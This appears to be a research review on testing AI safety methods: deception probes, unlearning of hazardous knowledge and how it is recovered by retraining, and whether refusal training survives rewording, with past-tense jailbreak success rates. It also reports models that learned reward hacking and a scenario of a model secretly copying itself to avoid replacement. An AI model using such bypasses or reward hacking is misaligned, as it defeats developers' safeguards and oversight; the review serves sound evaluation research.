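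More varied training data helped with only some kinds of failure. To test whether variety itself improves generalization, the researchers held out each kind of failure in turn and trained one monitor on the other six kinds together. They compared it with six narrower monitors, each trained on one of those kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The broad monitor did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but the results were similar on most of the other kinds.

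### Detecting lies

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) makes the same comparison as *WILDS*, using deception probes, to check whether new data is simply harder. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had AUCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets reached between 0.87 and 0.95. So the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the first probe had not learned to use it.

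The role-playing data could have produced a much better probe. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation and let the probe use only about 8 to 15 of them. They still trained the probe on role-playing, but chose the directions using labelled examples from the new dataset. This raised the two lower AUCs to 0.929 and 0.832. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions, without any new data, the AUCs rose only to 0.881 and 0.662.

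Lie detectors can also succeed by recognising how their dataset was made. Researchers often create lies for training by telling a model to lie in its system prompt, the text that sets up its role, so a probe can succeed by detecting that instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested for this with models that played characters such as a flat-earther. They counted the characters' false statements as lies and compared them with true answers given in the model's ordinary role. Most existing probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

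Von Klinski and colleagues then put the same true and false answers after the same flat-earther prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. One probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another from 0.862 to 0.438, both worse than guessing. A probe trained on true and false replies to identical prompts barely changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901. They also trained a new probe partly on questions where it had to give a false answer to follow the instructions, which broke the link between lying and disobeying. The new probe scored 0.980 and 0.976. This fix used different training examples, whereas those that failed for Fomin mostly reweighted or filtered existing data. The new probe may still rely on shortcuts that nobody has tested for.

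Lies that a model has been trained to tell may also differ from lies it is instructed to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as what they believed about the user's gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies.

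Cooney and colleagues then prompted ordinary models, without fine-tuning, to hide the user's gender. One probe still scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained models probably came from the fine-tuning. The other two detectors did badly, so the unfamiliar behaviour was enough to make them fail. A language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning did much better on lies that models had been fine-tuned to tell, scoring 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

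*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that access to more of a model's internal layers did not always help with detecting unseen types of lie, although using a larger probe did.

### When transfer is good

Lie detectors sometimes work on data from new sources. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset, tested them on another, and found that they worked reasonably well on Llama models. But on Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful replies.

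High scores on a new dataset can also be misleading. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), four of five deception probes had AUCs above 0.95 on one new dataset, but the best AUC on another was 0.706. The paper suggests this is because honest and deceptive examples in the training data and the easier test had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt, while in the harder test the answers differed too. High scores on the easier test may therefore show only that the probes could still detect differences in the system prompt.

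An earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), found something similar on a larger scale. It tested reward models, which score a language model's replies and which developers use in training, on 69 distribution shifts. Many of the shifts were extreme, but the models often performed well. After fine-tuning on Python programming, a model based on LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time.

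The models did much worse on other shifts, which the researchers designed to expose particular mistakes. For example, they preferred disobedient replies when the prompt offered a reward for disobeying. Across all the shifts, the model picked the better reply 66% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time with a rule that chose whichever reply was more predictable as text. Good answers are usually more predictable than bad ones in programming and history, so a model could do well on both without judging whether a reply followed the instructions. Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the model had learned this rule.

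They also compared training methods on the 15 hardest shifts, measuring how much each method improved on an untrained baseline on unfamiliar data, after adjusting for what the model was capable of. The method with the highest accuracy when trained and tested on the same kind of data, at 94%, improved on the baseline by 4%. A method with 86% accuracy on familiar data improved on it by 12%.

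## Does low accuracy on a benchmark show that a model has forgotten something?

A model that answers questions wrongly may still have the knowledge, so unlearning is harder to judge than attack detection, where a missed attack is a clear failure.

### The usual test

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, set a pattern that many later unlearning studies follow. They wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge, but publishing dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so they wrote questions about closely related knowledge, such as things an attacker would have to learn first. The published version has 3,668 four-choice questions, so a model that guesses at random would score about 25%.

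Li and colleagues use the test from the unlearning plan described earlier, which requires a low WMDP score with little loss on MMLU, and add MT-Bench, a test of conversation. They argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained to score low, but much weaker when the purpose of the training was to lower the score.

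They published the benchmark with an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which changes a few of the model's lower layers. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the quantity that RMU minimises as

L(θ) = E_(x∼forget) [mean_t ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_(x∼retain) [mean_t ‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖²]

Here t ranges over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text x, and M_θ(t) is the model's activations at t. The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text towards c·u, a fixed random vector. The second term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to the original model's activations, M_ref(t), and α sets the weight of this term.

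RMU trains a model to scramble its activations when it reads a certain kind of text. Nothing in the formula refers to where the facts are stored. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes the method as very sensitive to keywords, with activations staying distorted for the rest of the prompt after a hazardous concept appears. This distortion could block the facts without erasing them.

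In an earlier version of their paper, which used a related method called CUT, Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with probes and adversarial prompts and found none. But Deeb and Roger note that probes also fail on RMU models that other researchers have jailbroken, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Knowledge that comes back

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested the version of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, that Li and colleagues had released after applying the unlearning method RMU. It answered 14.6% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for the original model. A model that had only forgotten the material would be expected to score about 25% by guessing among the four options. This one scored lower because it often gave no usable answer. When it did answer, it was right 39.1% of the time.

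Rewording the questions, translating them or adding solved examples raised accuracy to at most 29.3%. That is twice the earlier score but hardly better than guessing, so the model may just have answered more often. Doshi and Stickland got stronger evidence that the knowledge remained by training the model on ordinary web text, after which it scored 65.7%, almost as high as before unlearning. RMU lowered the accuracy of a version of Llama 3 from 71.0% to 10.8%, and this training raised it back to 72.0%.

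General web text might contain some of the answers. To avoid this, Hu, Fu and colleagues trained unlearned models on paragraphs of public background knowledge that did not directly answer any test question (*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, 2024). A language model graded the models' responses from 1 to 10. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the forget-set text, the average grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2. Hu and colleagues call this benign relearning.

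They also built a toy case to see why this happens. They taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", unlearned the lists, then trained the model on pieces of them that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back too, although the new data didn't contain it. The longest retraining restored the pair in 100% of tests when the original lists contained it seven times, 23% when they contained it three times, and 0% when they contained it once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the association between them.

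How much of the erased information comes back depends on the new text. In the same toy setting, gibberish restored the pair in 9% of tests, and lists of women's names restored it in 20%. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a similar effect in a model simple enough for researchers to read its contents from the weights. With two of the erasure methods it tested, later training on data without the erased concept could make the concept detectable again.

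### A definition of removal

Since a hidden fact and an absent one can produce the same answers, Deeb and Roger define removal by the weights instead. Their example is the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and developers had trained the model and applied unlearning in that world instead. If unlearning removes the information, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

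I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer, treated as a random variable. θ stands for the weights after training, which depend on Y, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the weights are no help in working out the answer by any method.

The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out that the organisation is a million years old, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949 as its founding year.

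By this standard, asking the model a question is just one of many ways to look for Y in the weights, and other ways may find Y even if asking doesn't. Nobody can compute the mutual information for a large model, since that would mean retraining it many times with different facts, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

### Retraining on part of the material

The test has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that someone who knew all but one of them still could not guess the last.
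2. Split the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Apply unlearning to T and V together.
4. Give an attacker the unlearned model and the facts in T, and let the attacker retrain the model on T.
5. Measure the model's accuracy on V.

Since T contains no information about V, above-chance accuracy on V must come from information in the weights. If unlearning taught the model a general habit of withholding this sort of fact, then breaking the habit on T should also break it on V. If unlearning removed the facts, accuracy on V should stay at chance.

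Older relearning tests measured how fast a model relearned material from the forget set. Fast relearning was hard to interpret, because the model might have retained the facts without producing them, or it might have learned them again from the retraining data. Keeping V out of the retraining is meant to distinguish between these explanations.

Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E_(T,V) [Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_(T∪V)(θ)))]

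The developer applies an unlearning method to both sets, T and V. The attacker then uses T to modify the resulting model, choosing the attack that gives the highest accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The best unlearning method, U*, keeps that highest accuracy as low as possible. Deeb and Roger used one attack, retraining on T, so a stronger attacker might recover more than they did.

They summarise each result as a recovery rate:

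Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice on T can also teach a model how to handle the question format. The rate stays above zero even if the unlearned model can only guess. If guessing gives 25% and the original scores 80%, the rate is 25/80, or about 31%.

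The design works only if training on T does not teach V to a model that never learned either. As a control, Deeb and Roger used random birth years for invented people. They trained a model on T that had not been trained on any of these birth years before, and tried several settings. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets. The first covers the years of major 20th-century events. The second uses MMLU, with subjects grouped so that the groups share little information. The third is a version of WMDP without questions that rely on the same facts or test a skill, and the fourth is the set of invented birthdays. Each dataset has five parts of 157 questions, four for T (628 questions) and one for V. They ran each test with two choices of V, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points.

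The format also changed, from plain sentences during unlearning to multiple-choice questions during retraining and testing. Disrupting only one way of presenting a fact therefore does not count as unlearning it.

The unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Among versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, every recovery rate was above 88% for the three datasets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. Even when RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of what it had suppressed about historical dates.

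A test for hidden knowledge should detect knowledge that researchers deliberately put in the model. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to still be present. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the birthdays it targeted to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays of the same kind stayed at 82%. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back to 83%.

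When Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, however, unlearning appeared to work much better. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to what complete removal would give. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though this explanation is tentative because they had only one dataset of this kind. Many unlearning experiments begin by fine-tuning a model on made-up facts, which guarantees that the model had not learned them before. Success in these experiments may not carry over to facts learned from the original training data, which are the ones a developer worried about weapons wants to remove.

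A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing the facts in T might not expose those in V. The result can also depend on which examples are used for retraining, and for this reason *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls recovery after fine-tuning an unstable measure. The test is also hard to apply to targets that don't divide into independent facts, such as the ability to write code, because they can't easily be split into T and V.

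### Why the benchmark cannot rank methods

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that methods differ in how much they merely hide knowledge, so a benchmark score may not show which method is better. The paper uses the T and V test on Llama 3.1 8B, with 80% of the facts in T. The table gives some of its results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on those questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

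| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking trains certain layers so that their outputs no longer resemble the original ones. CIR and MCU are additions that steer unlearning away from the most common patterns in the activations. CIR filters the weight updates, while MCU, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, changes the training objective.

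Plain RMU and the best variant, in the last row, are less than three points apart after unlearning. After retraining they are 23 points apart, and RMU is almost back to its original score. A careful reader of the standard tests would already prefer the best variant, because RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points. The last two rows are more telling, because MLP Breaking with CIR alone does better than the best variant on both standard tests, with a lower WMDP score and a slightly higher MMLU score, yet regains more accuracy after retraining. The same reversal appears between RMU + CIR + MCU, which has the worst benchmark score in the table, and plain MLP Breaking, which recovers the most.

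Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for these differences. They split the activations on forget-set text into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the first few components, and retraining readily undoes those changes. With a simplified linear model of training, they derive how much of the change along component k retraining reverses:

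Recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T_r)

σ_k² is the variance along that component, T_r the number of retraining steps and c a positive constant. Where the variance is large, the exponential soon vanishes and recovery is nearly complete. Where it is small, the same retraining reverses little. MCU removes the large components from the unlearning objective, so that the changes fall mainly on the small ones.

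To check that the choice of components mattered, they removed the same number of random directions instead. On the cybersecurity questions, the model with random directions removed scored 19.9% after unlearning, six points lower than with MCU, but 37.6% after retraining, six points higher. Someone choosing between the two methods by the score after unlearning would have picked random directions, the method that held up less well to retraining.

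### Can a recovery test teach the answers?

All the evidence of recovery is open to the objection that the test itself may have put the knowledge into the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, and conclude that current evaluations can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works.

Their clearest experiment uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and chose Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known about these people. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Since the facts concern different invented people, learning some should not have helped with the rest, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly.

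If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, a researcher would have seen the same rise and concluded that the knowledge was still in the weights. Feng, Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to misleading correlations in the benchmark. If they are right, the model learned a shortcut of the kind that also inflates detector scores. Whatever the model learned, the experiment shows that two sets of facts can look independent when they are not.

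They raise a similar worry about prompts. One recovery method searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer a question when placed before it. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. The method reached nearly 55% accuracy on fewer than 1,300 biology questions from WMDP. Each four-way answer takes 2 bits, so storing that many correct answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The requirement is actually lower, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. In principle, the string could have contained the answers.

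That calculation shows how much such a string could hold, but it is harder to explain how the answers would get into it. The search used fewer than ten example questions, which can't reveal the answers to the other thousand or more. But it also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, so a little information may have leaked through that comparison.

Feng, Xu and colleagues tested the idea by overfitting a small Llama model to the biology questions, then using seven of those questions to search for a string that worked well on it. When they gave the string to the original Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string brought in knowledge. But the string could also have helped the model use knowledge it already had, since nobody had applied unlearning to the model. Testing a string tuned on a model without the overfitting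 would have helped separate these explanations.

Their last objection is that the results depend on format. With such a string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to pick a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Retraining also tended to restore accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters, but restored much less when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially for a method called NPO. Retraining needed fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data.

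They draw two principles from these results. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will really use the model, including open-ended questions. They recommend that researchers state how much information an attack could have added and report results for several formats.

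### How well the T and V test answers these objections

The worry about optimised prompts mostly doesn't apply to the T and V test, because the attacker starts with only the unlearned model and T. Retraining can change billions of weights and so could store far more than 1,500 bits, but any information about V still has to come from the model or T.

T itself might still teach V, which is the TOFU problem. The birthday control rules this out for the birthdays but not for historical dates, MMLU or WMDP, because the original model already knew those facts and so could not serve as a model that never knew them. Dividing by the original model's accuracy does not solve this, since both models could pick up the same shortcut from T.

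Indirect evidence from Xiao and colleagues makes it unlikely that shortcuts in T produced most of the recovery. After retraining on T, plain RMU scored 49.8% on WMDP's biology questions, while their best variant scored only 26.4%, about the level of guessing. On historical dates, the scores were 64.3% and 30.9%. Both models trained on the same T, so if T taught V, both should have improved a good deal. The best variant had kept nearly all its general knowledge and could presumably still learn. However, the comparison doesn't rule out that the method makes these particular subjects harder to learn.

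A direct check would give the same retraining to the unlearned model and to a model that never saw the forget set, then compare the two. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge graph embeddings, which store facts as links between entities and can be trained again from scratch with little compute. For a large language model, the check requires training a second model on data that excludes the forget set.

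Deeb and Roger only partly answer the format objection. They changed the format between unlearning and retraining, but they measured recovery only with multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues found that RMU models easily recovered on such questions but not when they had to complete sentences. This difference matters more for estimating how much practical help an attacker would get than for deciding whether the facts are still there. If nobody could guess the answers in V, a model that reliably picks the right letter must contain information about them, even if it writes them out badly.

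Failing to recover facts in one format does not show that a model has lost them, because another format might still bring them back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on sentences about the same people in a different format did not restore the forgotten facts, but training on sentences about other people in the same format did. A researcher who tried only the first kind of training would have reported that the unlearning was robust.

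### Forgetting or damage

A model may also fail to recover because unlearning has ruined it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to distinguish this from forgetting by testing the model on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material the model should retain, and general text. For WMDP, the related material includes harmless biology and computer security.

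They measure how strongly the model's error on each kind of text responds to small changes in each weight, and how much unlearning alters this sensitivity. For a set of texts C,

shift(C) = ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ / ‖F(C; θ)‖

F contains the average squared gradient of the error on C for each weight examined. θ is the original model and θ′ is the unlearned one. A well-targeted method should produce a large shift on the forget set and small shifts on the other two sets.

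On Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP, RMU came closest, with shifts of 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on the neighbours and 0.24% on general text. Gradient ascent produced shifts of 4.17%, 6.86% and 15.26%, so its largest shift was on general text. Both methods would look effective to someone who checked only WMDP accuracy, which RMU cut by 48% of its original level and gradient ascent by 55%.

Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained the unlearned models. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points on the forget set, while the models from gradient ascent and two other destructive methods regained between 0 and 1.2. The destructive methods had damaged general ability so much that retraining could restore little, so the small gains don't show that these methods had removed the knowledge. Models from three other methods regained almost nothing because those methods had barely changed them.

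A collapse this severe would lower a model's MMLU score, and Deeb and Roger guarded against it by limiting the loss of accuracy on the retain set. Damage to neighbouring subjects is easier to miss in a broad average. For example, RMU reduced accuracy on MMLU's questions about virology, college biology and computer security by 28% of its original level. Xiao and colleagues' best variant kept its overall MMLU score, so general collapse can't explain its low recovery, but it could still have lost accuracy in the few subjects closest to the forget set.

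The sensitivity measure cannot show whether knowledge is gone because, as Ataee and Triantafillou point out, a large shift could mean removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses what it knows. The measure also doesn't closely track loss of accuracy. One method, DPO, caused a shift more than twice as large on the neighbouring material as on the forget set, yet accuracy on the neighbouring material fell by only 6.6% of its original level. Across the 12 methods, how much larger the shift was on the forget set than on the neighbouring material had almost no correlation with the same comparison for accuracy (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou therefore use the measure to pick out models that need further testing, including relearning tests.

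## Does safety training hold outside the prompts and settings it was trained on?

Unlike unlearning, most safety training leaves a model's knowledge intact and changes how the model uses it. Developers can demonstrate good behaviour in only a tiny share of the situations a model will meet, and they have to hope that it carries over to the rest. Researchers have tested whether it does by rewording requests, moving models to new settings, and looking for behaviour that the training never demonstrated.

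### New wording

The simple change of wording that defeated refusal training in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 experiments was a change of tense. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, made 20 versions of each, and counted the attack as successful if any version drew an unsafe reply. They could only guess at what the companies' refusal data contained. But the models refused almost every direct request, so direct requests can stand for the familiar test. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack had these success rates on some of the models:

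| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |

Part of the jump comes from trying 20 times. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense version worked for 57% of requests, which is the fairer comparison with the 1%. If each try had a 57% chance of working on any request, 20 tries would have worked on practically all of them, so the 12% that were still refused must have been harder to break. Refusals generally held up best on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain telltale words.

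The rates also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as a second judge, the rate for GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88%. Many of the answers from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were also less useful to an attacker than its 78% rate suggests.

Testing only an older attack would have made GPT-4o look far more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo. That attack adds strings of text that a computer has optimised against a different model. By the second judge's count, it worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Rephrasing requests as past-tense questions worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o.

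Adding refusals of past-tense questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data closed this gap, but it also made the model wrongly refuse more often. On 100 borderline but acceptable requests, wrong refusals rose from 3% to 6% when refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, to 22% when they made up 5%, and to 61% when they made up 30%. The 5% mixture had already reduced the attack's success rate to zero, so adding more refusals had no further benefit on this test.

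In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses without targeting any one form of wording, such as the past tense. They generated many ordinary-sounding questions related to each harmful request, without telling the generating model to write attacks or using the target's replies to improve the questions. The success rate was 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. Because each request had many related questions, these rates are not the share of questions that got through. The questions also contained cues about the kind of answer wanted, so they differed from the original requests in more than wording.

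Addepalli and colleagues call their prompts "in-distribution" because the prompts resemble the natural text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The same prompts are out-of-distribution relative to the refusal data. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone planning a test has to specify which stage's training data it is supposed to resemble.

Both studies gave each request many chances to break a refusal. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the effect of a few fixed rewordings. Five models received 370 harmful requests in standard English, in a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of the two languages, and as an indirect question. Averaged over the models, the rate of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% for every wording. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a rewording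 and the standard form showed a statistically significant difference. Five were decreases in unsafe answers, and the other was an increase from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini in Chinese.

Individual requests were much less stable than the averages. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other wording. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests got an unsafe answer in the standard wording, but 27.8% did in at least one of the five wordings. Random variation in the model's output doesn't explain this, because no request went from safe to unsafe when Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording to two of the models five times. Rewording also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of harmless prompts that they had answered in the standard wording.

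Both the past-tense experiment and this one tested GPT-4o. Its rate of unsafe answers stayed between 4.3% and 7.0% across Zhou and colleagues' five wordings, whereas a single past-tense question got past its refusals for 57% of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's requests. The requests and judges differed, but a gap this large suggests that most rewordings leave refusals about as strong as before, while a few defeat them. A test with two or three paraphrases could easily miss those few.

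None of these models is recent. For newer models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports lower success rates for persuasive rewordings sent once, without feedback: 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. The share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded would probably be higher. The three models did not all face the same attempts, so the comparison is rough. Still, the later Fable release seems to have done worse than the earlier one, which is a reason to repeat such tests for each version.

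Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, first unmodified and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. They summarise the difference as a resilience gap:

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

Across the eight models, the average share of responses that violated the benchmark's safety standard rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

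A negative gap could reflect real robustness or errors by the models that judged the responses. Maple and colleagues also consider that a model might refuse because a prompt looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Since the benchmark contains only known techniques, a good score from this shortcut would be weak evidence of how the model handles a new technique that looks different.

### A new setting

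A model that behaves well in chat may later work as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps on its own to reach a goal. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic reported a case in which good behaviour in chat did not carry over to work as an agent. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means getting the reward in reinforcement learning without doing the task properly, for example by cheating on the tests that grade a program. Along with reward hacking, the models developed other kinds of misalignment. The researchers then safety-trained the models on chat-like prompts using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards answers people prefer.

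*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case in which safety training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the models acted as agents. The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 20% of agent tasks before the safety training might still do so in up to 14% afterwards.

The comparison with the earlier rate makes it unlikely that the agent tests were just harder. The same training removed all the measured misalignment in chat but much less of it in the agent tests. The chat result was accurate for chat, but it would have misled anyone who used it to approve the model as an agent.

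*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives general reasons to expect such gaps. It criticises tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing a child to lethal danger and keeping the child safe and entertained.

They argue that treating the answers as evidence about real behaviour requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the answers match what the same model does inside a scaffold, the software that supplies an agent with tools and information. The second, situation-generalization, is that the model's behaviour holds across the real situations it will meet.

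They concentrate on the scaffold, which changes what the model reads, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes information. In one of their examples, an AI company is about to replace a model. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it will. An agent in the same position would see lunch messages, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about a new release and a folder of deployment files. It would have to work out that the new release meant its replacement, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself.

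The questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour correctly. Psychologists face the same problem with people. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it are more outgoing, which researchers have to check by observing them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that this is still an open empirical question, so the untested assumption may turn out to be true. Their argument does show that a developer would have to measure both chat answers and agent behavior in the same model, and see whether they agree, before citing the answers as evidence about the agent. They also find a problem with the same structure in current alignment training methods, so better tests alone would not solve it.

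### Behaviour that training never demonstrated

Some developers hope that alignment midtraining will make models behave well in situations that safety training leaves out. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse. In alignment midtraining, the model trains on documents such as news articles, stories and textbook chapters about how AI systems behave or what rules they follow. Developers hope it will learn the underlying principles and apply them where post-training provided no examples.

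OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested one version of this question on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose a good action and another on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose a bad one. A third copy skipped this midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the midtraining.

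The most familiar test used multiple-choice questions about the kinds of scenario in the documents. The three copies scored in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in an earlier study that used the same documents. The differences were even smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook.

The copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The copy trained on good examples did better on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly on tests of the models as agents.

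Both midtrained copies scored at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. Without the copy trained on bad examples as a control, the researchers could have concluded that documents about good behaviour had improved the model's conduct in chat. Since documents about bad behaviour did about as much, OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the topic of AI alignment more prominent. The study covers one kind of document in one quantity, so its negative result is about that approach, not alignment midtraining in general.

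Baines, Bostock and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), used an invented world to control what a model learned at each stage of training. The model assigns crews to trading voyages, and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules never mention cost. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

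These examples fit either motive, just as the CoinRun levels fit either going to the coin or going right. Midtraining determined which motive each model followed. In new cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Changing 2% of the examples was enough to undo this. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The equivalent change cut the profit model's rate from 92% to 46%. The charter model had originally kept following the charter even when the required crew became more expensive, but after the 2% change its compliance dropped sharply as the price rose.

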